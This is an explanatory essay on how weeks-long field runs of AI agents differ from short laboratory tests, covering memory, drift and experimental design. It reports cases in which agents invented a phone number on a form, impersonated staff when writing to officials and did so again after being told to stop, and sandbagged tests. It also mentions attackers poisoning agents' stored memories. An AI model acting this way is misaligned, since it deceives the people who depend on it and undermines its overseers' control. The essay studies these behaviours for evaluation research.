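# What weeks-long AI agent field runs lose when compressed into short laboratory episodes

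## Field runs, laboratory episodes and three ways of shortening

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly and gives tools, so that it can work through a task instead of answering one question. Since early 2025, a few companies, charities and academic groups have left such agents to run shops, a café, radio stations and online projects for weeks or months, dealing with people who follow no script. Some of what the agents did was strange or worrying enough that researchers want to reproduce it under controlled conditions.

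In a *field run*, an AI agent works for days or weeks in an open setting, with people and systems the experimenters do not script. A *laboratory episode* is a short, repeatable test with a fixed starting point, in a world the experimenters build or simulate. *Compression* means turning a field run, or one behavior from it, into a laboratory episode. One view is that compression loses most of what made the field run worth watching, while the opposing view is that a field run provides little evidence in the first place because it is a single uncontrolled story.

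### How a long-running agent works

On its own, a language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, gives it tools, notes and a loop in which to act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as little more than that loop, in which the model repeatedly calls tools based on the task and earlier rounds.

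The FAQ of the AI Village, a project in which a group of agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals together in a group chat, plainly describes how an agent loop works. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation and tools, the agent's own notes, and the latest events. The model replies with one tool to use and the details of how to use it, such as where to click, what text to type, or what message to send to the group. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot, puts it into a new prompt and calls the model again. The model itself doesn't change between calls, so any continuity the agent has over a month comes from the text in its prompts and from the world outside.

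The length of that text is limited by the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The window is counted in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and hours of clicks and messages will outgrow it. The scaffold in Vending-Bench passes along only the latest 30,000 tokens of history and gives the agent databases to write in. In the AI Village, the scaffold prompts the agent every 40 actions to note down whatever it will need later, adds the note to the end of the agent's existing memory, and starts a new session from there. When the memory itself grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it shorter, which loses some information. According to the FAQ, an agent sometimes stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

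OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), keeps its memory in files. The paper describes a long-term memory file, a daily log, and an automatic prompt to save important information just before the scaffold compresses the context. On every turn, OpenClaw also adds files containing the agent's persona and operating instructions to the context, and the agent can edit these files. So an agent some weeks into a run may be following instructions that it partly wrote.

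### Open-world evaluations and the app-store experiment

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a standard definition of this kind of test. It sorts evaluations along five dimensions. *Openness* is whether the agent works in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). *Complexity and duration* is whether the task would take a person days or weeks and involve many interdependent steps. *Number of tasks* is whether the evaluation uses a large suite or only one or a few tasks that someone can inspect closely. *Human intervention* is whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. *Method of evaluation* is whether the evaluators mainly read logs or mainly average a score over many runs.

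No single dimension determines whether a project is an open-world evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues count a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into something a machine can execute), even though it took place in a sandbox, because it was one long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. Their criteria are too broad for questions about compression, since three of the five dimensions describe what the researchers do rather than what the agent encounters. The compiler project gave the agents no customers to deal with, so it was not a field run.

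Their own first experiment was one. They told an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, drafted and posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through the wait the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to sub-agents and switched to shorter daily memory files, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

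People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules and a scaffold crash. The fifth was due to the agent's own error. It could not find login credentials it had received earlier, and asked for help. The agent's other error showed up only in the logs. Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made up a plausible one instead of asking. Apple approved the app anyway, so a pass/fail score would not have revealed this error.

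A short laboratory episode could probably reproduce the invented phone number more easily than the lost credentials. A form that demands a phone number the agent doesn't have takes minutes to build, though the episode would also have to tell the agent that it will be judged on avoidable requests for help. The researchers had told their agent this, and they suspect it encouraged the agent to invent a number. The lost credentials are harder to reproduce because the agent lost track of them while it was monitoring the review, a stretch that a laboratory would be tempted to cut because nothing was happening in it. A single run can't show how often either error occurs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and warn that in evaluations of this kind the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between agents.

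### The field runs

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop for employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Kapoor and colleagues say the run lasted several weeks. The agent had limited contact with the outside world, since Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send real email.

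AI Digest, a charity, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025, starting with four agents and now with more than fifteen. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December of that year. The agents deal mostly with one another. Viewers could write in the chat during the early months, and the agents now need staff approval before they approach a stranger.

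Andon Labs moved on to larger premises in April 2026. It opened a store in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent, which was still open in August (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). It also opened a café in Stockholm, where a Gemini agent managed and human baristas served (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café was still open in November (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). The company also gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with the same starting prompt and $20, and let them broadcast to real listeners for six months (The Decoder, *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*).

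The *Agents of Chaos* study lasted two weeks in early 2026. Twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents on two Discord servers, and the organizers encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents.

None of these field runs consisted of one agent left alone under constant conditions. Fortune (2026) describes the manager of each Andon Labs business as a team, with a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and talking to customers. The company replaced Gemini with GPT at the café after some months, and Petersson (2026), in a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, like the earlier paper, adds that Gemini was running the café during the burst of launch publicity and GPT was not. In *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw was supposed to wake each agent every 30 minutes with a checklist, but these wake-ups often failed, and people initiated most of what the agents did. Anyone compressing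 a run like this first has to choose which part of the run and which version of the agent the episode will represent.

### Five features of a field run

A laboratory episode leaves out or imitates five things:

- *Accumulated memory* is everything left from earlier in a run that can affect the agent now: its context, its notes, the state of its surroundings and what others remember of it.
- *Drift* is a change in the agent's behavior over a run that the run's own history causes.
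- *Counterparties with their own motives* are the customers, suppliers, employees and other agents who deal with the agent and have aims of their own.
- *Real money and consequences* are gains, losses and harms that fall on actual people and remain after the run is over.
- *A responding audience* is the people who watch, read or listen, and whose reactions reach the agent while it is still running.

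Which of these an episode loses depends a good deal on how the experimenters shorten the run.

### Three ways of shortening

The obvious way to shorten a run is to use fewer steps, either by stopping early or by setting a smaller task. This takes little compute, but it removes anything that needs time to build up. In a 30-action episode, a fresh agent using the AI Village's scaffold would finish before its first prompt to write a note.

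Another way to shorten a field run is to simulate the clock. In Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending-machine business, each tool call advances the clock by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after at most 2,000 messages and usually takes five to ten real hours. The model that got furthest reached day 222, averaging about nine messages per simulated day, so less happened in each day than in a real shopkeeper's. The successor covers a full simulated year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands among the additions, so how much happens in a simulated day depends partly on the benchmark's design.

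The remaining way is to start in the middle, with the experimenters giving the agent a past. They can invent one by writing the notes, old messages and account balances that several months of work might have left behind, or they can save a real one. Andon Labs creates a *deployment fork* by copying a running deployment, including its history, and continuing the copy in simulation. Petersson does this because of the single-story problem. When the Gemini radio station granted a listener's request for a song with strong Nazi associations, the company learned that this could happen, but it could not set up hundreds of equivalent stations to find out how often. From a fork, it could put the same request to each of four models 25 times.

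A saved history contains details that experimenters would not think to include in an invented one, which seems like a strong reason to prefer forks where they are available. However, a fork needs a field run to copy from, and after the copy everyone the agent deals with is simulated, including the listeners, who were real in the field run.

### Length and openness

A laboratory episode can take little calendar time and still involve many steps. The simulated vending business is a laboratory episode by any reasonable reading, since it always starts with $500 in the bank, a formula determines customer demand, and another language model writes the suppliers' replies. Yet a typical run of the original version consumes around 25 million tokens. This figure somewhat overstates the run's length, because the scaffold resends up to 30,000 tokens of history at each step, so most of the 25 million is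 probably repeated text. Even so, a full run has enough steps to outgrow the model's context window, which forces the agent to fall back on its notes, and it lasts long enough for habits to set in.

An agent that trades real money for three days is in a field run, though a brief one, because other people's trades move the prices and someone bears any loss. Three days is not an unusual length; *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature that judges trading agents largely over hours to days. A run this short may well end before any slow change in behavior could show.

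Length and openness are therefore separate properties, and a test can be open in some respects but not others. In February and March 2026, a tournament called DX Terminal Pro let 3,505 agents trade their users' own funds for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that began as jokes). The money and the market were real, but *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) lists a single venue and a bounded set of actions among the tournament's limits, so these agents had far less room to do something unexpected than a café manager with an email account. The agents made 7.5 million model calls, or roughly 2,100 each. A run of the simulated vending business has up to 2,000 messages. Calls and messages are not quite the same unit, but the two tests are about equally long in steps, even though the tournament took three weeks in a live market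 and the simulation took less than half a day and involved no people.

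## What it means for a behavior to depend on something the laboratory leaves out

A behavior *depends* on a feature of a run if removing the feature, with all else equal, stops the behavior or changes its rate. People who distrust short tests usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. An agent did something notable in a field run.
2. What it did depended on some feature of that run, such as weeks of notes or a customer with something to gain.
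3. The laboratory episode lacks that feature, or has a stand-in that doesn't do the same job.
4. So the laboratory result is poor evidence about what agents do in the field.

The loss of credentials in the app-store experiment seems to fit this argument, with the long wait for Apple as the feature missing from the laboratory. The argument is valid, so a defender of short tests has to reject the record of what happened, the claim that the behavior depends on the missing feature, or the claim that the laboratory's substitute for that feature fails.

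### Misread records

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced six of these viral stories to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li's method relies on the schedule of OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the agents. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular times, while human prompts will make its posting less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li treats as human-influenced.

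Irregular timing is weaker evidence of human prompting than it looks. OpenClaw's wake-ups often failed in the *Agents of Chaos* study, and similar failures on Moltbook would make an agent running on its own look prompted. Li tested the method on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall. That fits Li's reading, though it may mostly show which owners were paying attention. Anyone with the right key could also post as any agent, so the record can't establish that the agents did these things on their own, and a laboratory's failure to reproduce the religion would show nothing about compression.

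Impersonation is less of a risk for operators who keep complete logs, but Kapoor and colleagues say that transcripts of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and that any single pass through them may miss something notable. They add that the only write-ups often come from the people who ran the experiment.

Laboratories have a version of this problem too. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that agent benchmarks typically report only a pass or a fail. If an agent invented a phone number, a pass alone would hide it in a sandbox just as it would in the App Store. But laboratories have an advantage, because anyone who doubts the interpretation of an episode can run that episode again.

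### One run and the missing comparison

To say that a behavior depends on a feature is to make a claim about what would have happened without that feature. Even if the record of a single run is sound, it doesn't include a version without the feature to compare against. Repeating the run later may not provide a valid comparison either because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, the information an agent can find online grows, so the same evaluation is no longer comparable a year later.

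Even a large collection of runs may not contain a good comparison. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) is a case study of web agents that try to act on page elements that don't exist. To find the cause, a researcher would like to compare a mistaken action with a correct one that differs in only one respect, but in practice the two can come from different pages, tasks and points in a run.

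*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related complaint about research on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its overseers would reject). It compares this research to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and finds that scheming studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. A field run with one agent and one history has no control condition, but the timing of a behavior can still provide some evidence of what it depends on.

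### Daily chances

Suppose an agent has a fixed 1% chance each day of making a misstep, such as paying a fake invoice. The chance that it gets through 30 days without one is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, so the chance of at least one is 26%. If thirty fresh agents each run for one day, the chance of at least one misstep among them is also 26%, so splitting the month into days loses nothing when the daily chance is constant.

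Now suppose an agent has no chance of making the misstep for 20 days and a 3% chance on each of the next ten, perhaps because a forged supplier record has entered its notes by then. The chance of a month without the misstep is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, so the chance of at least one is again 26%. But a fresh one-day episode is always a first day, when this agent has no chance of making the misstep, so no number of such episodes will show it.

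| Chance of at least one misstep | Steady agent (1% every day) | Late agent (0% for 20 days, then 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day run | 26% | 26% |
| 30 fresh one-day episodes | 26% | 0% |
| 300 fresh one-day episodes | 95% | 0% |
| 300 one-day episodes starting from day 21 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Both agents have a 26% chance of slipping within the month, so a misstep in a field run doesn't by itself favor either description, but its date can. The probability of a first misstep between day 21 and day 30 is about 8% for the steady agent and 26% for the late one, so seeing one then favors the late agent by a little over three to one. This is some evidence, but far from proof, and it is weaker if someone chose day 20 as the dividing line after seeing when the misstep happened.

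If a laboratory runs 300 fresh one-day episodes and observes no missteps, the usual conclusion is that the chance of a misstep is below about 1% per episode, with 95% confidence. If the chance were 1%, 300 episodes without a misstep would occur about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049). Dividing three by the number of episodes is a quick way to get this limit.

Even where history makes no difference, 300 clean episodes rule out only daily chances above 1%. The steady agent's daily chance is 1%, which amounts to a 26% chance per month. To show with the same confidence that the monthly chance is below 5%, the laboratory would need about 1,750 clean episodes. For the late agent, the 300 episodes set no limit on the chance of the behavior after day 20.

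The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every case and that the episodes are independent draws from the situations of interest. If the grader misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 2%. If the laboratory ran a single scenario 300 times, the limit applies only to that scenario, which may not include the customer who would have triggered the behavior.

Longer episodes can restore the history that short ones leave out, but they use many more tokens. Three hundred complete runs of Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending business without a misstep would put an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of a misstep per run, including missteps that depend on anything that builds up inside the simulation. At 25 million tokens a run, that would take about 7.5 billion tokens. Starting 300 short episodes from the notes of day 21 would take far fewer, but someone would need to have those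 notes and a reason to pick that day.

Researchers can also vary task length deliberately, though few agent benchmarks do, according to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). The paper makes tasks longer and records how the mix of failures changes. This method could distinguish an agent that stays steady from one whose problems appear late, if those problems come from the number of steps. Adding steps won't reveal a problem caused by someone the agent meets in the third week.

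### When two features act together

One way to find out which feature matters is to start with a bare episode and restore one feature at a time. With five features, this takes six experiments, one with the bare episode and five that each add a single feature. This method can miss a behavior that needs two features at once.

Suppose a shop agent gives away stock only when a customer reminds it of a promise it recorded weeks ago. The behavior won't appear if the laboratory restores only the notes, because no customer who stands to gain is there to mention the promise, or only the customer, because the agent has no record of the promise. All six experiments come out negative, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that neither memory nor counterparties matter.

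Starting with all five features and removing one at a time works better in this case, because removing either the notes or the customer stops the giveaways. But this method fails when either of two features is enough by itself to cause the behavior. If a forged note and a cheering audience would each trigger the behavior, it continues when only one is removed, and so appears to depend on neither. The method also requires an episode with all five features, which laboratories have trouble building.

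Each feature can be present or absent, so five features make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 episodes takes 9,600 episodes. A well-chosen half of the combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each feature and each pairwise interaction, if interactions among three or more features have no effect. Both designs treat memory as something an agent either has or lacks, but a week of notes may affect behavior differently from a month of notes.

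*SchemeArena* (2026) uses a factorized design, varying several conditions separately, to study when agents scheme. Because real software interfaces change or disappear, it doesn't require live ones. Instead, another language model, GPT-4o, makes up the tools' outputs for every model tested and every setting. Using the same simulator throughout makes comparisons between settings fairer, but a behavior that depends on a reply GPT-4o would never write will be missing from all of them.

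### The objection that a model only receives text

A more fundamental objection to the claim that a stand-in fails is that a language model receives only text and some images, so the probability of each possible next action depends only on the model, its settings and the contents of the prompt. Real money and the passage of time can affect its behavior only by changing the prompt. An agent on day 30 is the same model with a prompt that reflects 30 days of business. If two prompts are identical, the model will respond with the same probabilities, even if one came from a café in Stockholm and the other from a researcher's text file. A laboratory can therefore in principle supply whatever the agent perceived in the field.

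This is correct for a single decision, and it rules out some tempting claims. Whether money is real can affect a behavior only through the text that real money tends to produce, such as bank statements and complaints from people who lost some. It also makes some compressions easy. For example, a laboratory can use a deployment fork to repeat the Gemini radio station's response to a single song request.

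Inventing a history is harder when the agent can look up more text. The vending-machine agent has at most 30,000 tokens of history in its prompt, which someone could write in a few days. But an agent with tools can also open last month's invoices, search its inbox and check its bank balance, so inventing a month of café business means writing records that all agree with one another and with the agent's notes. One delivery that doesn't match its invoice may be enough to make the agent suspect a test. Researchers can't safely write only the important parts, since they usually don't know which parts are important.

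A saved history avoids most of this work, but it is only one history. How often a behavior occurs in the field depends partly on how often the situations that provoke it arise. Replaying one saved prompt a thousand times gives an accurate estimate of how often that prompt produces the behavior, but doesn't show how often similar situations arise.

A behavior can also depend on the environment responding to what the agent does. A recording contains no response to actions the agent didn't take in it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes offline environments, which consist of recorded runs, from online ones, which respond to the agent. Mind2Web, an offline test, gives an agent saved copies of web pages and compares its predicted actions with those recorded by human annotators. WebArena, an online test, provides working websites. If an agent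 clicks an unexpected button, WebArena returns a page, while Mind2Web only marks the click wrong.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a system where an operator states a goal and a language model adjusts a network to meet it. To work out what would have happened under a different goal, a researcher can rerun the model but has to simulate how the network would respond to the model's new action.

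The simulator can itself be learned from old recordings. Liu, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a model to predict how an environment would respond to a new agent, and report that it ranks agents accurately without running them in the real environment. Ranking agents by performance probably requires a less accurate simulator than estimating how often an agent does something strange. If a customer reaction is absent from the recordings, the simulator has little to learn it from.

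Small errors also accumulate. If each reply from a simulated supplier has a 99% chance of being one a real supplier might give, independently of the rest, the chance that 100 replies are all realistic is 37%. Over 2,000 replies it is practically zero. Most of these errors won't affect the behavior under study, but it is hard to know which ones will without field data for comparison.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which examines which reconstructed contexts are fit for later analysis, describes a way to check a reconstruction. Its method, ReplayRCA, restores a saved state, tries a changed action, and also repeats the original action as a placebo. If the repeated action doesn't lead to its original outcome, any difference seen after the changed action may come from chance or a flaw in the restored state, rather than from the change. This precaution is sensible, but it would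 be much harder to take with a café, because nobody can return the customers to an earlier state.

The "only text" objection therefore holds for a single decision made from a saved prompt, but it weakens with each later exchange because the simulator has written more of the text.

### Three senses of survival

A behavior can survive compression in three senses: it can still occur, it can occur as often as before, or it can have the same cause. People who disagree about whether a laboratory result carries over are sometimes using different senses.

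A café agent might refund 2 in 100 dubious complaints in the field but 40 in 100 in a laboratory episode with very insistent simulated customers. The laboratory reproduces the behavior but not its rate. If the experimenters make the customers more polite until the rate falls to 2 in 100, the rates match, but the causes may still differ. Perhaps the field agent gives refunds because its notes describe the complainers as loyal regulars, while the laboratory agent does so because it was instructed to keep customers happy. Rewriting the instructions would then fix the laboratory agent but not the field agent.

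Gerson and Aditya report a real case in which a behavior's apparent cause, self-preservation, was misleading, although both versions of the test were run in the laboratory. They replicated a test in which a model reads that if it scores above 50% on some arithmetic questions, it will not be deployed and will undergo unlearning (training meant to remove an ability). DeepSeek R1, which can score close to 100%, scored 50% or lower in 60.5% of runs. Its written reasoning kept returning to a sentence in the prompt about determining whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded from it that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers deleted that sentence, made the file wordier and moved the rule about consequences into a changelog, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. Similar changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

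Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the instructions fully explains the low scores. That may be slightly too strong, since moving the rule to a changelog also made it less prominent, which might have reduced the influence of a weak preference for staying deployed. But confusion clearly explains most of the low scores. If an agent in a field run failed a test on purpose to avoid retraining, the original episode would reproduce the behavior, possibly at the right rate, but lead engineers to the wrong repair.

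### Mook, Levitt and List

Psychologists and economists were debating artificial experiments long before language-model agents existed. Mook, writing in *American Psychologist* in 1983, objected to critics who dismissed experiments because the setting or the sample was unlike the real world. Experimenters often have aims other than predicting the real world, such as testing a theory about what ought to happen in the laboratory or showing "what can occur, even if it rarely does". When they do generalize, an artificial setting can strengthen the conclusion. For example, an agent that invents a phone number in a bare episode, with no deadline and nobody pressing it, is arguably more worrying than one that does so after ten days of trouble with Apple's forms.

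Mook's argument is a good defense of laboratory results that show a behavior *can* occur, but it helps much less with negative results. An experimenter who sees no invented phone numbers has learned that the behavior is absent or rare under those conditions, and the argument gives no reason to extend that finding to a café.

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, were more skeptical. They were writing about economic games that measure fairness, trust and generosity, and they listed five things besides the payoffs themselves that influence how people behave in a laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They express part of this as an equation for the satisfaction a person gets from an action *a*:

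U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

How a person acts can depend on the action's effect on their wealth, its moral cost or benefit, the stakes, the strength of social norms against it, and the degree of scrutiny. A laboratory usually increases scrutiny and often lowers the stakes, so it tends to make people look kinder than they are elsewhere.

Their best example comes from List's own work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to dealers on the floor of a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, a higher offer bought little extra quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and was also likely to come back. Dealers could be fair in both places, but apparently for different reasons: scrutiny in the laboratory and reputation at the show.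 The show is also a real case of two features acting together, since neither grading nor the prospect of repeat business was enough alone.

Not all five of these factors apply to AI agents. People who volunteer for experiments may differ from people who don't, but a laboratory can test the same model that ran the shop, in as many copies as it needs, as long as the developer keeps the model available. Scrutiny has a counterpart in *simulation awareness*, an agent's recognition or belief that its situation is a test.

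Subjects bring some context into the laboratory that the experimenters did not put there. Levitt and List describe how the Orma, a people in Kenya, recognized an experimental game about shared funds as similar to the *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for roads and schools, and gave generously. An AI agent likewise brings its training to every test, but it has the context from its previous six weeks of work only if someone supplies it.

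Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, reply that much of this dispute is about the size of laboratory effects, when most experimenters expect only the direction to hold elsewhere. Levitt and List largely accept that the direction does hold. Kessler and Vesterlund use a framework from Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome Y depends on the factor under study, X₁, and on everything else. For the size of the effect to carry over, X₁ has to act separately from everything else, and Y has to change in a straight line with X₁. The conditions for direction are much weaker. Increasing X₁ must always push Y the same way, and changes in everything else must not reverse it.

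This is encouraging for compression. If longer notes make an agent more likely to honor a false promise in the laboratory, they probably do so in a shop too, even if the rates differ greatly. But the agent with the recorded promise shows a problem with findings of *no* effect. Longer notes change its behavior a good deal, but only when a customer mentions the promise. A laboratory test without that customer gives a misleading negative result, even though the effect never reverses direction and Kessler and Vesterlund's condition therefore holds.

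Kessler and Vesterlund also report a reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who argues that the five factors matter less than Levitt and List suggest, that experimenters can adjust a laboratory to resemble a particular setting, and that there is no evidence that experiments designed this way fail to generalize. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, respond that strong conclusions require more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and the settings of interest.

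In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) has since argued that laboratory and field designs estimate different quantities, so a gap between their results needn't mean that either is wrong. A laboratory can enforce the conditions that a causal claim requires. An experiment in a working market can't control most of those conditions, but it measures how people behave in that market when they don't know that anyone is studying them.

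This literature gives AI field runs only limited support, because the field experiments that Levitt and List recommend use randomization. At the card show, List controlled what the buyers offered, so he could compare the results of different offers. A café with one agent and one history has no such comparison. Its operators could add one by withholding the agent's notes about a random half of its customers and checking whether the agent treats the two halves differently. This would test whether the agent's behavior depends on memory while keeping the real people and real money, though imperfectly, because customers talk to each other and buy from the same shelves.

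## Accumulated memory and notes

If a café withheld its agent's notes about half of its customers, much of the agent's past would still affect it through the invoices in the inbox and the customers' memories of what it had promised them. Accumulated memory has four layers, and a laboratory can copy some of them much more easily than others.

### Four layers of memory

*Text in the context window* is exact, and the agent doesn't have to look for it, but in a long run newer text soon replaces it.

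*Notes and summaries* are what the agent wrote down for later. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent in the company's office shop had tools for saving information such as current balances and projected cash flow. Notes can last for months, but they contain only what the agent chose to record, in its own words.

*The state of the surroundings* is what the agent's actions have left in the world, such as stock on the shelves, files, sent emails, bookings and debts. This layer is usually more accurate than the notes, since a box of napkins is there whether or not anyone recorded it. But the agent learns about the box only if it checks or someone tells it.

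An agent can't search what other people remember. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), an employee at Andon Labs' San Francisco store said it was the easiest job he'd ever had and called the AI manager "a damn near non-entity". The agent's files may not record this opinion, but it probably affects how he treats the agent's next instruction.

Which notes get into the context depends on the scaffold. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints OpenClaw's default instructions. At the start of a session, an agent should read its persona file, a file about its user, and its daily notes for today and yesterday. It should read its long-term memory file only in a private chat with its owner, because that file may contain things strangers shouldn't see. Every few days it should review the daily notes, copy anything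 important into the long-term file and delete whatever is out of date.

Under these rules, the agent can recall something from three days ago only if it copied the event into the long-term file or has some reason to search for it. It also has a longer memory in a private chat than in a group chat on the same afternoon. So "the agent's memory on day 30" is ambiguous, and anyone copying it into a laboratory has to decide which version they mean.

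### How an error in a note spreads

Suppose a supplier offers a café agent milk at 9 kronor a liter, but only on orders above 200 liters.

1. The agent writes "Milk: 9 kronor/liter" and leaves out the condition. This does no harm yet, because the supplier's email is still in the context window.
2. The email drops out of the context. The note stays, with no sign that anything is missing from it.
3. A week later the agent reads the note as fact, orders 40 liters and gets a bill at 12 kronor a liter.
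4. The agent compares the bill with the note and concludes that the supplier has overcharged it. It sends a complaint and writes a second note: "Supplier charges more than agreed."
5. The next time the agent shortens its notes, it merges the two into "Unreliable milk supplier, find another." The price, which anyone could have checked, has disappeared, and a judgment has taken its place.

By this stage, correcting the original note wouldn't undo the damage, because the error has spread from the notes to a complaint in the supplier's inbox and to the supplier's memory. An outsider can also start this process on purpose. Wilson and colleagues cite Srivastava and He (2025), who show that attackers can poison an agent's stored memories.

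A rough calculation shows why checking old notes matters more in a long run. Suppose each daily rewrite has a 2% chance of garbling a given fact. If the agent never checks its notes, the chance that the fact is wrong after 30 rewrites is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the agent has a 10% chance each day of comparing a wrong note with the original record and fixing it, the share of wrong notes levels off at about 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 17%. After one day, about 2% of notes are wrong in both cases. A one-day episode can therefore measure how carefully an agent writes notes, but it would miss the difference between an agent that checks old notes and one that doesn't.

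Some agents have written about this problem themselves. Wilson and colleagues reproduce a Moltbook conversation between two of their agents, one running on Claude Sonnet and the other on GPT, about what happens to a memory that an agent keeps reusing. The Sonnet agent wrote that you can count the uses of a memory but "cannot detect what 50 uses did to it". That is a fair description of step 2, but it isn't evidence that the agent's own notes had gone wrong. A fresh model without notes could have written the same post, because models learn from plenty of human writing about unreliable memory.

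### The café's repeated orders

Missing notes can also cause errors. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* that the Gemini agent running the Stockholm café ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny shop in its first weeks. It ordered far too much bread on some days and on others missed the bakeries' deadlines, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the likely cause was the agent's limited context window. Once earlier orders are outside it, she said, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

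This is a good explanation for duplicate orders, but not for every strange order. The company's post, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes the agent buying 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes on purpose because the fresh ones kept spoiling. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, which looks more like ignorance of the kitchen than forgetting. The 6,000 napkins could be one badly judged order or several forgotten ones. To find out how much of the problem was memory, someone would have to count the odd orders that repeated an earlier one.

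Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 didn't end the forgetting. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the new agent booked a 150-person event and failed to pass the news on. It also gave up a game of chess against a barista after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. A few moves take up very little text and were probably still in the context, so the agent may have been bad at working out the position rather than forgetful. A laboratory could test that in minutes. The booking failure is harder to reproduce because it requires a gap between making the booking and having a reason to mention it.

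The café agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, someone told the agent to stop, and it did the same thing again under a different colleague's name. Perhaps the instruction was no longer in its context, or the agent took it to cover only the first colleague. Better memory would fix the first problem, and a clearer rule would fix the second. To help tell which occurred, experimenters could run a deployment fork with the original instruction back at the top of the prompt and see whether the impersonation stops.

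Repeated orders are easier to reproduce in a short episode than they look, because an agent that has lost its order history is in much the same position as a new agent that never had one. A laboratory could give a fresh agent a full storeroom and a message from a barista that napkins are running low at the counter, then see whether it checks the stock before ordering. This would show that the behavior can occur but not how often, since the rate in a real café depends on how quickly orders leave the agent's context and how often someone asks for more. Varying the amount of history the agent can see, as the original vending simulation did, gets a little closer to estimating that rate.

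### The store's lost handbook

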